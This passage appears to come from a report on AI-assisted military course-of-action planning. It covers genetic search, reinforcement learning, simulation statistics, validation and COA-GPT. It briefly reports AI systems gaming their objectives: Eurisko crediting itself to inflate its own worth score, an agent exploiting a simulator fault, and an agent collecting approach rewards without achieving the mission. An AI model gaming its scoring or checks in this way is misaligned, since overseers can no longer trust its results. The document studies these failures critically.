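A Swedish program described in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) keeps much of this design. It places a defending battalion's platoons in 14 boxes of terrain on the Rådmansö peninsula. Sixteen platoons can be placed in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. The program starts with 256 placements spread evenly over the possibilities. It then generates new ones, 60% of the time with a genetic algorithm and otherwise by moving one platoon to another box, usually a nearby one. For ten platoons,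 it had to evaluate only about 4,500 placements, which took 456 seconds on average.

That is around ten placements a second, against 50 plans a second for FOX-GA on a 1990s workstation. The Swedish program is probably slower in part because it also replans during the battle. Whenever a group of platoons wins a fight, the program tries up to 40 new sets of destinations for each surviving platoon and continues with the best. In other respects the model is no more detailed than FOX-GA's. It calculates losses from US Army tables of force ratios, without regard to terrain or weather, and the enemy platoons keep to fixed routes however the fighting goes. Those fixed routes probably help explain why seven platoons were enough to stop sixteen in this scenario.

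Schubert and colleagues also handled near-identical plans differently. They let the search run freely and grouped similar placements afterwards, so that the officer could look at the best of each group. With seven platoons there were 51 groups, and only two contained a placement that stopped the enemy. The researchers worried that an officer who sees only the top plan can only accept or reject it, and might ignore the tool.

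OpSim used the extra computing power to simulate the battles themselves. Cole Engineering Services, a US simulation company, built it in 2018 to run inside SitaWare, the software on which the Army's command post system is based. It was meant to run one plan against one enemy plan at least 30 times in under five minutes. *Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022) reported 270 runs of a five-hour brigade battle in just under three seconds.

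OpSim runs about 90 battles a second, compared with 300 for FOX-GA, but it simulates each battle in much more detail, including sensors, weapon ranges, ammunition and fuel. It also repeats the same plan with different random numbers. At OpSim's speed, the invented brigade could complete its 9,600 runs in under two minutes. The Norwegian prototype SWAP runs at about seven times real time, so a single five-hour battle would take more than 40 minutes.

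In the original version of OpSim, officers drew friendly and enemy plans in SitaWare. OpSim simulated these plans and displayed the results in a decision matrix, but it did not generate plans itself.

### Starting from the commander's plan

The Artificial Intelligence Course of Action Recommender is designed to improve a plan the staff already has. The US Army's C5ISR Center developed it with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* (Schwartz, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) presents a version in which the staff enters a friendly plan and an enemy plan. The program then repeatedly changes the friendly plan and simulates each revision to see whether it does better. This method suits a headquarters with modest computers and does not require a large collection of past plans to train a model.

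The Recommender treats a plan as a schedule of tasks. A genetic algorithm adjusts the start times, and the user decides which tasks it may move and how far (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021, *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*). Suppose the invented brigade's plan has eight tasks with five possible start times each, which makes 390,625 schedules. If higher headquarters has fixed the times of five tasks, only 125 remain, few enough to simulate them all. The program might then find that the bridging trucks should leave two hours earlier, so that they reach the river with the infantry.

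Schwartz and colleagues also restricted the search to changes that make sense under military doctrine. This keeps the running time down but rules out any improvement that doctrine does not cover.

*Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming* (Dominguez, McDermott and Brown, 2020) shows that the early prototype displayed the original timings beside the suggested ones. A later version, described in C4ISRNET's *Army AI helper would suggest actions in multidomain fights*, graphed each option's performance against that of the commander's plan. The officer could replay the simulated battle for any option, pausing it or speeding it up. Pete Schwartz, who worked on the tool at MITRE, said users could then decide whether they trusted the simulation in that instance. Replays partly solve the problem of officers reading a ranking without having watched any of the battles,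 although each replay shows only one run.

To find out what staffs wanted, Dominguez and colleagues interviewed six wargaming experts who taught at Army leadership schools. One asked for help picturing several enemy plans at once. The team concluded that the software should help staffs see moves, reactions and counteractions unfold over time, which is a different task from finding the highest-scoring plan.

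According to C4ISRNET, the Recommender found improvements in commanders' plans. An improvement here means a better result in the simulation that guided the search. Starting from the commander's plan also makes the advice easier to check, because officers know the original and can see what has changed. But adjusting start times cannot turn an attack along the northern road into one along the forest track. FOX-GA could have found the forest-track plan, but nobody on the staff would have thought it through.

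### Learning by trial and error

Apart from language models, which draft the plans in the Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT, the main alternative to a genetic algorithm is reinforcement learning. A genetic algorithm starts a new search for each scenario. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent fights many simulated battles and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in any situation. After each action the agent receives a reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total:

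G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. The plan is the sequence of moves the trained policy produces.

Reinforcement learning requires designers to define the possible situations, actions and rewards beforehand, and the agent then needs a very large number of simulated battles to learn from. *IFPV* (2026), which proposes a different kind of plan generator, argues that these requirements make reinforcement learning resource-intensive to use when circumstances change quickly.

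Park, Logie and colleagues trained an agent to command a force of 13 units in OpSim against a fixed enemy plan. After 30,000 battles the agent had learned to use its attack helicopters, and after 420,000 it had learned to call for artillery. By 950,000 it was completing the mission, using a route that the human planners had not chosen. Training took two weeks on a supercomputer running 100 copies of the simulation in parallel, and it produced one new plan for one piece of ground against one enemy plan. The agent also had complete information about every friendly unit, which no headquarters has in a real battle.

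A small unit in the field doesn't have a supercomputer or two weeks to spare. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, tried reinforcement learning on a desktop computer costing about $5,000, with a six-hour limit. A simulated squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy a similar squad in a mock village. After 3.8 hours the agent's rewards had levelled off, but it had never destroyed the enemy, and four variations on the training also failed. Corbett attributes this to the agent settling too early on a mediocre solution.

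The rewards may also have been at fault. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier killed, and ended the episode. Every decision that took the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002, which could add up to 10 points over 5,000 steps. In the basic version, the agent averaged 7.75 points without killing anyone. The only version with any kills averaged about one kill and 2.04 points per episode. This resembles the body count problem, except that the measure rewarded approaching the enemy instead of killing them.

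Corbett now proposes giving the agent the leader's own plan as an example to improve on, so it does not begin with random movements. This is similar to the idea behind the Recommender, but Corbett has not yet tested the proposal.

Another remedy is to leave the agent less to decide. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, compared three ways of commanding six or nine units on a board of 10 by 10 hexagons, always against an opponent that followed a script:

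| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Scripted rules for every unit | −1 |
| Learning agent that controls each unit directly | −603 |
| Learning agent that sets objectives, with scripted units | 490 |

In the third method, the agent chose one of 49 areas for each group of three units, and scripts handled the moving and fighting. This combined method had a large advantage over the others, but the advantage varied, and in one of the five sets of scenarios the method averaged only 13. Black and Darken tested the agents on the same scenarios and against the same opponent as in training, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would handle a new enemy. Both kinds of agent were still improving when training stopped.

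Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, also cut down the choices by building knowledge of military operations into the policy. They sped up the simulated battles with a surrogate model, which approximates a slower simulation and ran at about 10,000 times real time. Because the slower simulation is itself approximate, a staff using such a tool would be relying on two layers of approximation.

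### An enemy that chooses its reply

So far the enemy has had a fixed plan or followed fixed rules. A real enemy will try to find the reply that does the most damage. Suppose the brigade's two plans score as follows, depending on where the enemy puts its main defence:

| | Enemy defends road | Enemy defends track | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern road | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Forest track | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

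Averaging the scores, as FOX-GA does, favours the road. An enemy who expected this would defend the road and hold the brigade's score to 0.2. A cautious staff might instead compare each route's worst score and pick the track, which scores at least 0.4.

Game theory suggests choosing at random, with a one-in-five chance of taking the road. The expected score is then 0.52 wherever the enemy defends, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 and 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.4 both equal 0.52. If the enemy also randomizes optimally, the two sides are in equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing its approach alone. Few commanders would want to pick a plan at random, especially for a battle they will fight only once. Still, the gap between 0.4 and 0.52 gives the staff an idea of how much being predictable lowers the expected score.

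Such a table is too large to fill in when each side has thousands of plans. One method, called double oracle, starts with a few plans for each side and solves that small game. It then searches for each side's best reply to the other's current mixture of plans, adds those replies to the table and solves the game again. It stops when the search finds no better reply for either side.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves along with it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that reached superhuman level this way in an online strategy game where players see only part of the map. The paper also cites work suggesting that general learning methods, if well tuned, can match specialised ones such as double oracle.

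A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play it millions of times. Military planning has these advantages to a much lesser degree. If the simulator has a flaw, both sides may learn to exploit it. The two sides' aims may also not be exact opposites, since an enemy might willingly give up the river crossing to gain a day's delay. When Park, Logie and colleagues let both sides learn in OpSim, each policy kept changing in response to the other, which made the results hard to analyse, so they gave the enemy a fixed plan written by people.

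Even a small search for enemy replies can make a plan look worse. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 50 invented scenarios with randomly generated plans and no learning. The friendly side won 92% of battles when the enemy made a single random reply. When the enemy generated eight replies and used the one with the highest quality score, the friendly side won 82%. The battle model is very crude, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but a tool that tests each plan against only one enemy reply will probably make its plans look too good.

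The enemy's strongest reply is also not always the most likely, because its commander may be badly informed, short of fuel or under orders to hold a town. Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, aim instead to predict what the enemy will probably do, which requires knowing about that enemy as well as the simulation. Human opponents could also expose weaknesses that self-play misses. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reported plans for US service members to play against an AI-controlled enemy in simulated wargames.

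### Turning orders, maps and equipment into data

Before any of these methods can run, someone has to put the mission into a form the simulation accepts. This work was largely manual in 2017. Harder (2017), in *Automated Battle Planning for Combat Models with Maneuver and Fire Support*, noted that the combat simulations then in service could not plan automatically for several units under one command, so planning a simulated battle went only as fast as people could enter the details. Preparation time also matters in any comparison of software with human planners, including the Air Force's DASH experiments.

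Linking the simulator directly to the command system saves much of the typing. OpSim reads plans from SitaWare. Corbett's prototype takes positions and routes from the Tactical Assault Kit, a widely used US military mapping program, and builds a matching scenario in the simulator. It reproduced a squad moving along its planned route, but the simulated soldiers could not scout ahead, take cover in buildings or call for artillery, so a plan that depended on any of these would lose that part in the transfer.

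Intent is even harder to convey to a machine. Amar Marathe, who manages COA-GPT at the Army Research Laboratory, described doing so clearly as a major scientific hurdle. Soldiers using the testbed can draw on a shared map as one way to communicate their intent.

Goecks and colleagues converted a brigade exercise into a scenario for the commercial game StarCraft II. They drew the terrain on a grid of 256 by 256 tiles and set the scale from known distances between landmarks. They represented each military unit with the closest match in the game, using space marines for infantry and a heavily armoured soldier called a Marauder for mortars. They took unit speeds from the exercise's orders and weapon ranges from public sources, but estimated how much damage units could inflict and absorb, aiming for a battle that would challenge both sides. This makes sense for training an AI agent, but a staff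 that used the same values to compare real plans would be relying on a balance of strength chosen to make the game challenging.

Equipment tables also contain judgements. Schubert and colleagues give a full-strength armoured battalion a combat value of 1.0 and rate other units against it. Someone has to decide whether an infantry battalion with new anti-tank missiles, for example, is worth 0.5 or 0.7, and every force ratio involving that battalion depends on that value.

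Cyberattacks are especially hard to represent in a simulation. Dan O'Neill, an engineer at the C5ISR Center, told C4ISRNET that an attack could, in very rare cases, bring down an entire operation at once. His team considered simulating these effects by lowering a unit's combat power or shortening the range of its systems. A steady 10% reduction in strength might give the right average loss over many battles, but no single run would include the collapse that staff should prepare for.

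For reinforcement learning, the data must then be converted into a fixed-length list of numbers. Park, Logie and colleagues used 37 numbers for each unit. Sensor ranges went up to 30,000 metres while damage had only three levels, so they rescaled all the values to a common range to stop the larger ones from dominating. They also sorted the enemy equipment in view into ten categories and counted the items in each, so the list stays the same length however many vehicles appear. As a result, the agent may be unable to distinguish between two tanks that differ in armour or range.

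Repeating the simulation does not remove errors in its input data. The Swedish program assumes that all friendly units travel at 30 km/h. Under the same assumption, the invented brigade's vehicles would cover a 12-kilometre forest track in 24 minutes. If they could actually manage only 10 km/h among the trees, the trip would take 72 minutes, and all 200 runs of the forest plan would be 48 minutes too fast. The road plan might be unaffected. The forest plan's average score could therefore be wrong even if it looked very precise.

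In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, an agent built its tactics around a simulator fault that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. Such faults often go unnoticed until someone examines the agent's behaviour after training. Vidra and colleagues found another fault when they changed a scenario setting and the results stayed the same. The program had recorded the setting as a label and gone on generating the same plans. Staff officers can run the same check on their own data, for example by halving the fuel stock to see whether any plan's score changes.

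## What a simulated ranking does and does not show

The invented brigade's tool has ranked 48 plans by efficiency score, and the staff has to decide how far to rely on that ranking. That depends on how much the scores vary by chance, which enemy plans the tool tried, how many plans it searched, and how closely its simulator resembles a real battle. An officer with a calculator can check all of these except the simulator's realism. The weights in the scoring rule can also change which plan ranks first, but the checks below treat the rule as fixed.

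### How many runs a lead needs

Say the leading plan averages 62 out of 100 over 30 runs and the next plan averages 60. Scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 12, so about two-thirds of them fall within 12 points of the plan's average. The average is itself uncertain. Its standard error, roughly how far it is likely to be from the result of an unlimited number of runs, is

SE = s ÷ √n

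where s is the standard deviation and n the number of runs. Here that is 12 ÷ √30, or about 2.2 points. A difference between two plans contains the chance error of both, which makes its standard error √2 times as large, about 3.1 points. Two equally good plans would finish at least 2 points apart more than half the time, so a 2-point lead means little.

With a standard deviation of 12 points, reducing the standard error of the difference between two plans to 1 point takes 288 runs per plan, because 2 × 12² ÷ 288 = 1. Equally good plans would then score 2 or more points apart only about 5% of the time. All 48 plans would need 13,824 runs, which a simulator as fast as OpSim could finish in about two and a half minutes. SWAP would need more than eight days to run a single plan 288 times through a five-hour battle. Even with OpSim's speed, Park, Logie and colleagues reported the losses under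 their trained agent's plan from only 10 runs. At the same standard deviation, comparing two plans on 10 runs each would leave a standard error of 5.4 points.

Pairing the runs can save time. If the tool starts both runs in a pair from the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of simulated luck, both plans get some of the same good and bad luck, which partly cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores, 144 paired runs give the same precision as 288 unpaired ones. The saving shrinks if the plans lead to fights in different places, because the same random numbers then decide unrelated events.

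A commander will fight the battle only once, however, and an average is a poor guide to one battle. Even if the 2-point lead is real, the better plan would come out ahead in only about 55% of battles. The spread of scores may matter more than the average. A plan with an average of 60 scores below 40 about once in 20 runs if the standard deviation is 12, and about once in six if it is 20. A tool that prints only the averages would show the two plans as equal.

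### Averages, worst cases and regret

As with FOX-GA's scores, an average over enemy plans can hide a collapse against one of them. Here a cautious plan and a bold one each face three enemy plans:

| | Enemy plan 1 | Enemy plan 2 | Enemy plan 3 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 62 | 60 | 58 | 60 | 58 | 23 |
| Bold plan | 85 | 80 | 21 | **62** | 21 | 37 |

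The bold plan leads if all three enemy plans are equally likely. If the intelligence officer raises the probability of the third to one half and gives the others a quarter each, the bold plan's average falls to 51.75 and the cautious plan leads with 59.5. The cautious plan takes the lead once the third enemy plan's probability passes about 37%. Few intelligence officers would claim they can tell 37% from 33%, so the staff shouldn't treat the bold plan's lead as settled.

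The worst-case rule compares only each plan's lowest score, so it picks the cautious plan, whose lowest score is 58, over the bold plan, whose lowest is 21. The rule needs no probabilities, but whoever writes the list of enemy plans can strongly influence the choice. Suppose someone adds a fourth enemy plan, in which the enemy has twice as much artillery as anyone believes it has, and the cautious plan scores 15 against it while the bold plan scores 20. The rule would then pick the bold plan, even though the enemy almost certainly doesn't have that much artillery.

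Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best score any listed plan achieves against the same enemy plan. The cautious plan's regrets are 23, 20 and 0, and the bold plan's are 0, 0 and 37. The regret rule, which selects the plan with the smallest maximum regret, therefore also favours the cautious plan. This rule and the worst-case rule can give different results. If the bold plan scored 40 against the third enemy plan, its largest regret would be 18 and it would rank first under the regret rule, but the cautious plan would still rank first under the worst-case rule.

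A plan that nobody would choose can still change which plan the regret rule selects. Adding a reckless plan that scores 100, 10 and 10 raises the cautious plan's largest regret from 23 to 38, while the bold plan's stays at 37. The rule then selects the bold plan, although neither plan's scores have changed. A list of 48 machine-made plans may well include such a reckless plan, so the staff should remove plans it would never use before calculating regret.

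Comparing plans by their average scores makes most sense when the staff has decent grounds for its probabilities and the force can recover from a bad result. A brigade that is the division's only means of crossing the river has more reason to look at the worst case. If the rules favor different plans, sending scouts to find out which plan the enemy has chosen may be more useful than arguing about the rules. A brigade that knew this in time could use the bold plan against the first two enemy plans and the cautious plan against the third. It would average 74.3, which is 12 points more than with the bold plan alone.

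### Why the winning score is usually too high

Even a tool with unbiased scores will tend to overstate the value of the plan it recommends. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Each score is the plan's true value plus some error, so a plan can rank first because it is good or because its error is favourable. Comparing more plans makes a large favourable error more likely.

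If 20 plans are all worth exactly 50 and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 5, the top score will average about 59. With 1,000 such plans, it will average about 66, although the top-scoring plan is still worth 50.

The proof takes one line. Write V for a plan's score and μ for its true value, and let w be the plan with the highest score and b the plan that is truly best. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

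The left-hand inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the right-hand one holds because no plan has a higher score than w. If the scores are unbiased, V_b − μ_b averages zero, so the winner's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

The effect weakens when the plans differ in true value. For three plans with true values one standard deviation of error apart, the highest score identifies the best plan 73% of the time and overstates the winner's value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave the overstatement as 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure after a reader, Tim Nieman, alerted them to a mistake in their simulation model. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, still reproduced the old figures.

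If every score has the same amount of error and the staff knows nothing else about the plans, the top-scoring plan is still the best guess. But picking the highest score tends to select one that is too high, which matters if the staff uses it to decide whether 66 is good enough to attack at all. It also affects comparisons with the staff's own plan. If officers draw up a single plan with a true value of 58, its score will average 58, because nobody selected it for scoring well. It will usually score lower than the best of 1,000 machine-made plans whose true values are all 50.

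When the errors come from chance, the simplest remedy is to choose the winning plan on one set of runs, simulate it again with new random seeds, and report only the second average. Cross-fitting uses the data more efficiently by splitting it, using one part to choose and the other to estimate, and then swapping the parts. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an econometrics paper comparing ways to estimate the value of a selected option, found that cross-fitting performs best when the options are similar, as plans at the top of a ranking often are.

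Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to treat the scores sceptically and pull them towards what one would have expected beforehand:

adjusted score = m + (score − m) × t² ÷ (t² + e²)

Here m is the expected value of a typical plan, t is the standard deviation of true values among plans, and e is the standard error of this plan's score. With m at 50 and t at 5, a plan that scores 64 on 10 runs drops to 58.9, while one that scores 63 on 200 runs drops to 62.6. The plans switch order because the first score was much less certain. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. A staff might estimate m and t from earlier searches over similar ground, but it will have no such searches in the first week of a war against a new enemy.

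These remedies work much less well if the error is in the model. If a missing weight limit on the farm bridge adds 5 points to a plan's score, it will add 5 points in the second set of runs too. Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated errors, which push all the scores the same way, reduce the overstatement. Errors that favour only some plans are worse, and a wider search is more likely to find the plans they favour.

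### Verifying, validating and accrediting a simulator

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines three separate judgements about a simulator. Verification establishes whether the program matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation establishes how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation officially certifies that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose.

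If the specification gives vehicles a speed of 30 km/h on a forest track and the program moves them at that speed, the program passes verification. Validation would involve timing real vehicles on such tracks, and might show that they manage only 10 km/h. Whoever accredits the simulator then has to decide whether it is still good enough for a particular use, such as comparing road attacks by a brigade.

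Defense Department policy requires any simulation that supports the department's decisions to be accredited for each intended use. Accreditation for training recruits therefore does not cover judging maneuver plans. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on how simulations represent foreign forces, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for terrain. The records must list the simulator's limitations and assumptions, and officers should read that list before they read the ranking.

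Weapons testing has stricter rules than the general policy, which describes measuring uncertainty only as a supplementary method. Under the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), testers must use live data to measure the uncertainty in a simulation's results. They may not accredit a simulation until they have validated it for the part of the operating range where they intend to use it. These rules do not govern a staff's choice of plan, but a staff could apply the same reasoning and treat a score for an infantry attack through forest as an extrapolation if the validation data came from desert tank battles.

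### Comparisons with real battles

In The Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017), the American soldier and historian Trevor Dupuy accepts a combat model as valid only if it consistently reproduces the winners, loss rates and advance rates of a number of historical battles. He concedes that historical records are imprecise, but holds that neither sound mathematics nor an experienced officer's approval can replace them.

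Few combat models have been tested against real operations. The US Army's Center for Army Analysis compared its Concepts Evaluation Model with the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, looking at the final front line, total tank losses and ammunition use. The Dupuy Institute's *Battles versus Campaigns (for Validation)* (2019) calls the result fairly good, but adds that the analysts did not compare individual engagements. Errors in individual engagements can cancel out over a campaign, so a model can match the campaign's totals and still be wrong about a single brigade attack. The Dupuy Institute's *Modeling, Simulation & Wargaming* describes the Ardennes comparison as one of the few real validations by anyone outside the institute. The institute has its own combat model, so it has an interest in that judgement.

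Researchers have also tested the equations underneath many models. Lanchester equations calculate each side's losses from the size of the two forces. In the best-known form, for forces B and R,

dB/dt = −aR and dR/dt = −bB

so each side loses strength at a rate proportional to the enemy's numbers, with a and b standing for how effective each side's weapons are. Dinges (2001), in a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, tried to validate Lanchester equations against 15 days of detailed records from both sides at Kursk, the great tank battle of 1943. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, searched for the parameter values that best matched the daily data from both battles. The Dupuy Institute's verdict on the tests of Lanchester equations against these two databases is that the equations failed. According to Lucas and Turkes, models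 of warfare still use them widely.

A model can predict some results of a battle well and others badly. The Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Theory of Combat* describes a test of the institute's own model on an American attack at Hill 252 in the First World War. The model predicted casualties quite well, but it also predicted a draw and an advance of 0.2 km, when the attackers actually won and advanced 2.9 km. The analysts then rated the American troops as 1.5 times as effective as their opponents. With that change, the model predicted the right winner, but its predicted advance was still only 0.6 km and its casualty figures became noticeably less accurate. An efficiency score based on losses would therefore have been fairly accurate for this attack, but one based on ground gained would have been badly wrong. Staff officers planning a future attack also cannot adjust troop quality to match the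 result, because they don't yet know who will win.

Historical records can't be used to fully test a model's ranking of plans, because the rejected plans were never carried out. Records from Hill 252 can show whether a model predicts the attack that took place, but not whether it would be right to rank that attack above another. A good match with past battles is therefore only indirect evidence that a model ranks plans correctly.

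### When the search finds a loophole

Eurisko, written by Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford University, is a well-documented example of a program getting the most out of simulated rules. In July 1981, Lenat entered a championship in San Mateo, California, for *Traveller*, a tabletop science-fiction wargame. Each player designed a fleet within a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. Eurisko had developed Lenat's fleet over some 10,000 simulated battles (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*).

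Most players brought about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In its first tournament battle it lost 50 ships and destroyed 19, which left Eurisko with 46 and its opponent with one. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed vessel that was almost impossible to hit. The program had discovered its value in a simulated battle, when a lifeboat survived for many rounds after the other ships were gone. Eurisko won the tournament easily. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but it won again. They then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

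Lenat estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the victory, partly because he had weeded out mistakes as the program ran. The victory was genuine because the opponents were bound by the same rules, but a real enemy is not bound by the rules of a staff's simulator. If those rules make a lightly armed screen of vehicles almost impossible to hit, a search will fill the top of the ranking with plans that use one, and the brigade will discover in combat that the vehicles are easier to hit than the simulator predicted.

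One of Eurisko's rules of thumb even exploited a loophole in the program's own scoring. Eurisko gave each rule a number for how much it was worth, and Lenat noticed that this rule's number kept rising. The rule only found the most valuable new ideas in the system and entered its own name as their creator.

Park, Logie and colleagues treat this tendency partly as an advantage. Their trained agent exploited whatever worked, which helped them find unexpected behaviour in OpSim, and they propose using such agents to stress-test simulators. A staff can crudely test any ranking by looking for features that the best plans share. If 12 of the brigade's 48 plans use the farm bridge, about two or three of the top ten should use it by chance. If nine do, either the bridge is a real advantage or it is modelled wrongly, and an engineer should look at it before anyone briefs the commander.

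### Using simulation to find out how a plan fails

Seehuus and colleagues, the Norwegian researchers behind SWAP, suggest using simulation to explore a bad case, a likely case and a good case and learn what drives the outcome, instead of, or in addition to, searching statistically for the best plan. Seehuus, Rise and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Cloud-based decision support system for planning military operations*. War is a contest of wills and seldom follows the plan, so one important purpose of planning is to prepare for when the plan fails.

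In practice the staff takes one plan and changes its assumptions until it breaks. The brigade's forest plan depends on bridging trucks reaching the river with the infantry. Runs with the trucks at different times might give these results:

| Delay to bridging trucks | Runs in which the brigade crosses by dawn |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 2 hours | 44% |
| 3 hours | 12% |

The plan still works if the bridging trucks are an hour late, but not if they are two hours late. Knowing this, the staff can send the trucks earlier, find a second set, or agree to switch the brigade to the road if the trucks have not passed a certain village by 2 a.m. They would not have known to do any of this from an efficiency score of 62. The result is also easier to check than the score, because the logistics officer knows how often bridging trucks run two hours late, but nobody on the staff can judge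 a score of 62 from experience.

Software can do some of the searching. *Simulation-based decision support for evaluating operational plans* (Schubert, Moradi and colleagues, 2015) describes a Swedish tool that finds a plan's most influential actions and the limits beyond which an operation risks drastic failure. One of its methods, a regression tree, finds the yes-or-no question that best separates high-scoring runs from low-scoring ones, then repeats the search within each group. For the forest plan, the first question might be whether the trucks were more than 90 minutes late, and the next whether the enemy's reserve had moved before midnight.

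Ben-Haim's lecture notes offer a way to compare plans by how much error they can withstand. In a simple version of his method, known as info-gap analysis, a plan's robustness is

robustness = (score − required score) ÷ error scale

where the error scale reflects how wrong the score might be. Suppose the brigade needs at least 40. A plan that scores 65 with an error scale of 10 has a robustness of 2.5, and one that scores 60 with a scale of 5 has a robustness of 4, so the lower-scoring plan is safer. If the brigade needs 58, the figures become 0.7 and 0.4 and the preference reverses. The commander has to say what result would be good enough, which is often easier than putting probabilities on enemy plans, but someone still has to estimate the error scales.

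Using simulation to look for failures doesn't produce a winner, so the commander has to weigh one plan's late trucks against another's exposed flank. It also takes many runs. Testing every combination of ten assumptions at three settings each requires 59,049 cases, and at 30 runs per case even OpSim would need about five and a half hours for one plan. Changing one assumption at a time takes only 630 runs, or about seven seconds, but misses failures that occur only when two assumptions are wrong together. A staff that spends the night looking for failures will examine three or four plans and may never see an unusual one that a search across many plans would have found. The cadets' trial of SWAP compared it with traditional planning, not with a ranking tool, so it cannot show which use of simulation leads to better plans.

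The method is also limited by the simulator's gaps and errors. If the model has no weight limits, a search for failures will not reveal that the farm bridge is too weak. Faults in the rules can produce false failures as easily as false winners, though a false failure probably does less harm, since it usually leads to an hour's work on a problem that does not exist. The simulation also leaves out human decisions. JAPCC, NATO's air power think tank in Germany, notes that a simulation removes them to study the range of outcomes from a given set of variables, while in a wargame the players' decisions, and their reasons for them, are the most important data. The runs will include an enemy commander who panics, or who guesses that the brigade is coming through the forest, only if someone on the staff added him.

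The cadets' feedback persuaded Seehuus and colleagues that a planning tool must make its model's limits explicit, so that users know when to rely on their own judgement instead of the software's advice. A staff with a fast simulator could use it to rank the 48 plans and narrow them to three, then spend the remaining time looking for ways those three could fail.

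## Revising plans with the tool and the feedback loops this creates

An officer who disliked all of FOX-GA's plans had to change its settings and run the genetic search again. A tool built on a language model also accepts objections in ordinary prose. Suppose it proposes sending the invented brigade's main force along the forest track. The operations officer replies that the reserve must stay west of the village until the bridging trucks have passed. The tool revises the plan, the simulation runs again, and the score drops from 64 to 61. She can accept the lower score, withdraw her condition or try a different one within a few minutes.

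The simulator applies a limit entered in the data to every later run, as it did with the engineer officer's 30-tonne limit for the farm bridge. A comment is only added to the text that the language model reads before writing the next version. The model will usually follow the comment, but it isn't guaranteed to. It may also rewrite the whole plan, so a request about the reserve can end up moving the artillery, and ten comments later the condition about the reserve may have disappeared. Officers should put firm limits into the data where they can, and have the software list every difference between one version and the next.

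### How COA-GPT turns comments into plans

The Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT is the best-documented tool of this kind. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested it with two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo for text and GPT-4-Vision for text with a picture. Both models date from November 2023, so the results describe three-year-old technology.

Goecks and Waytowich put everything the models needed into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and did not retrain either one. The prompt described the model's job as helping a commander develop COAs, and required a command for every friendly unit. The response template included an explanation of why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, as doctrine requires. The prompt's only doctrine was a few sentences naming six forms of maneuver, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones, with almost nothing on when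 to use each. The models' training data probably contained far more doctrine.

The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The prompt gave coordinates for four bridges and listed the type and position of all 16 friendly and 17 enemy units. GPT-4-Vision also received a satellite image with the forces marked on it. The model ordered each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. A modified version of StarCraft II then simulated the battle. Each friendly unit kept the same order throughout, and the enemy defended fixed positions at three crossings.

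Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments on every plan to make the comparison fair. In the first, they told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. In the second, they told it to have only the scout unit hold the northern bridge and to send all other units except the aviation, in two groups, towards the enemy's two artillery units.

Together, these comments settled the task of all 16 units. After the second, little was left to the model except assigning units to groups. The experiment shows that the model could turn an officer's instructions into a working plan, which is useful, but much of the credit for any improvement belongs to whoever wrote the comments.

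### What the 2024 experiment found

In COA-GPT's scoring rule, the bridges were the key terrain. Each unit that crossed one earned 10 points, but seizing the objective earned none.

Without any comments, the text-only version had a higher average score than any of the reinforcement learning agents, and the version with the picture did about as well as the agents. Comments raised the average scores and made them less variable. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert.

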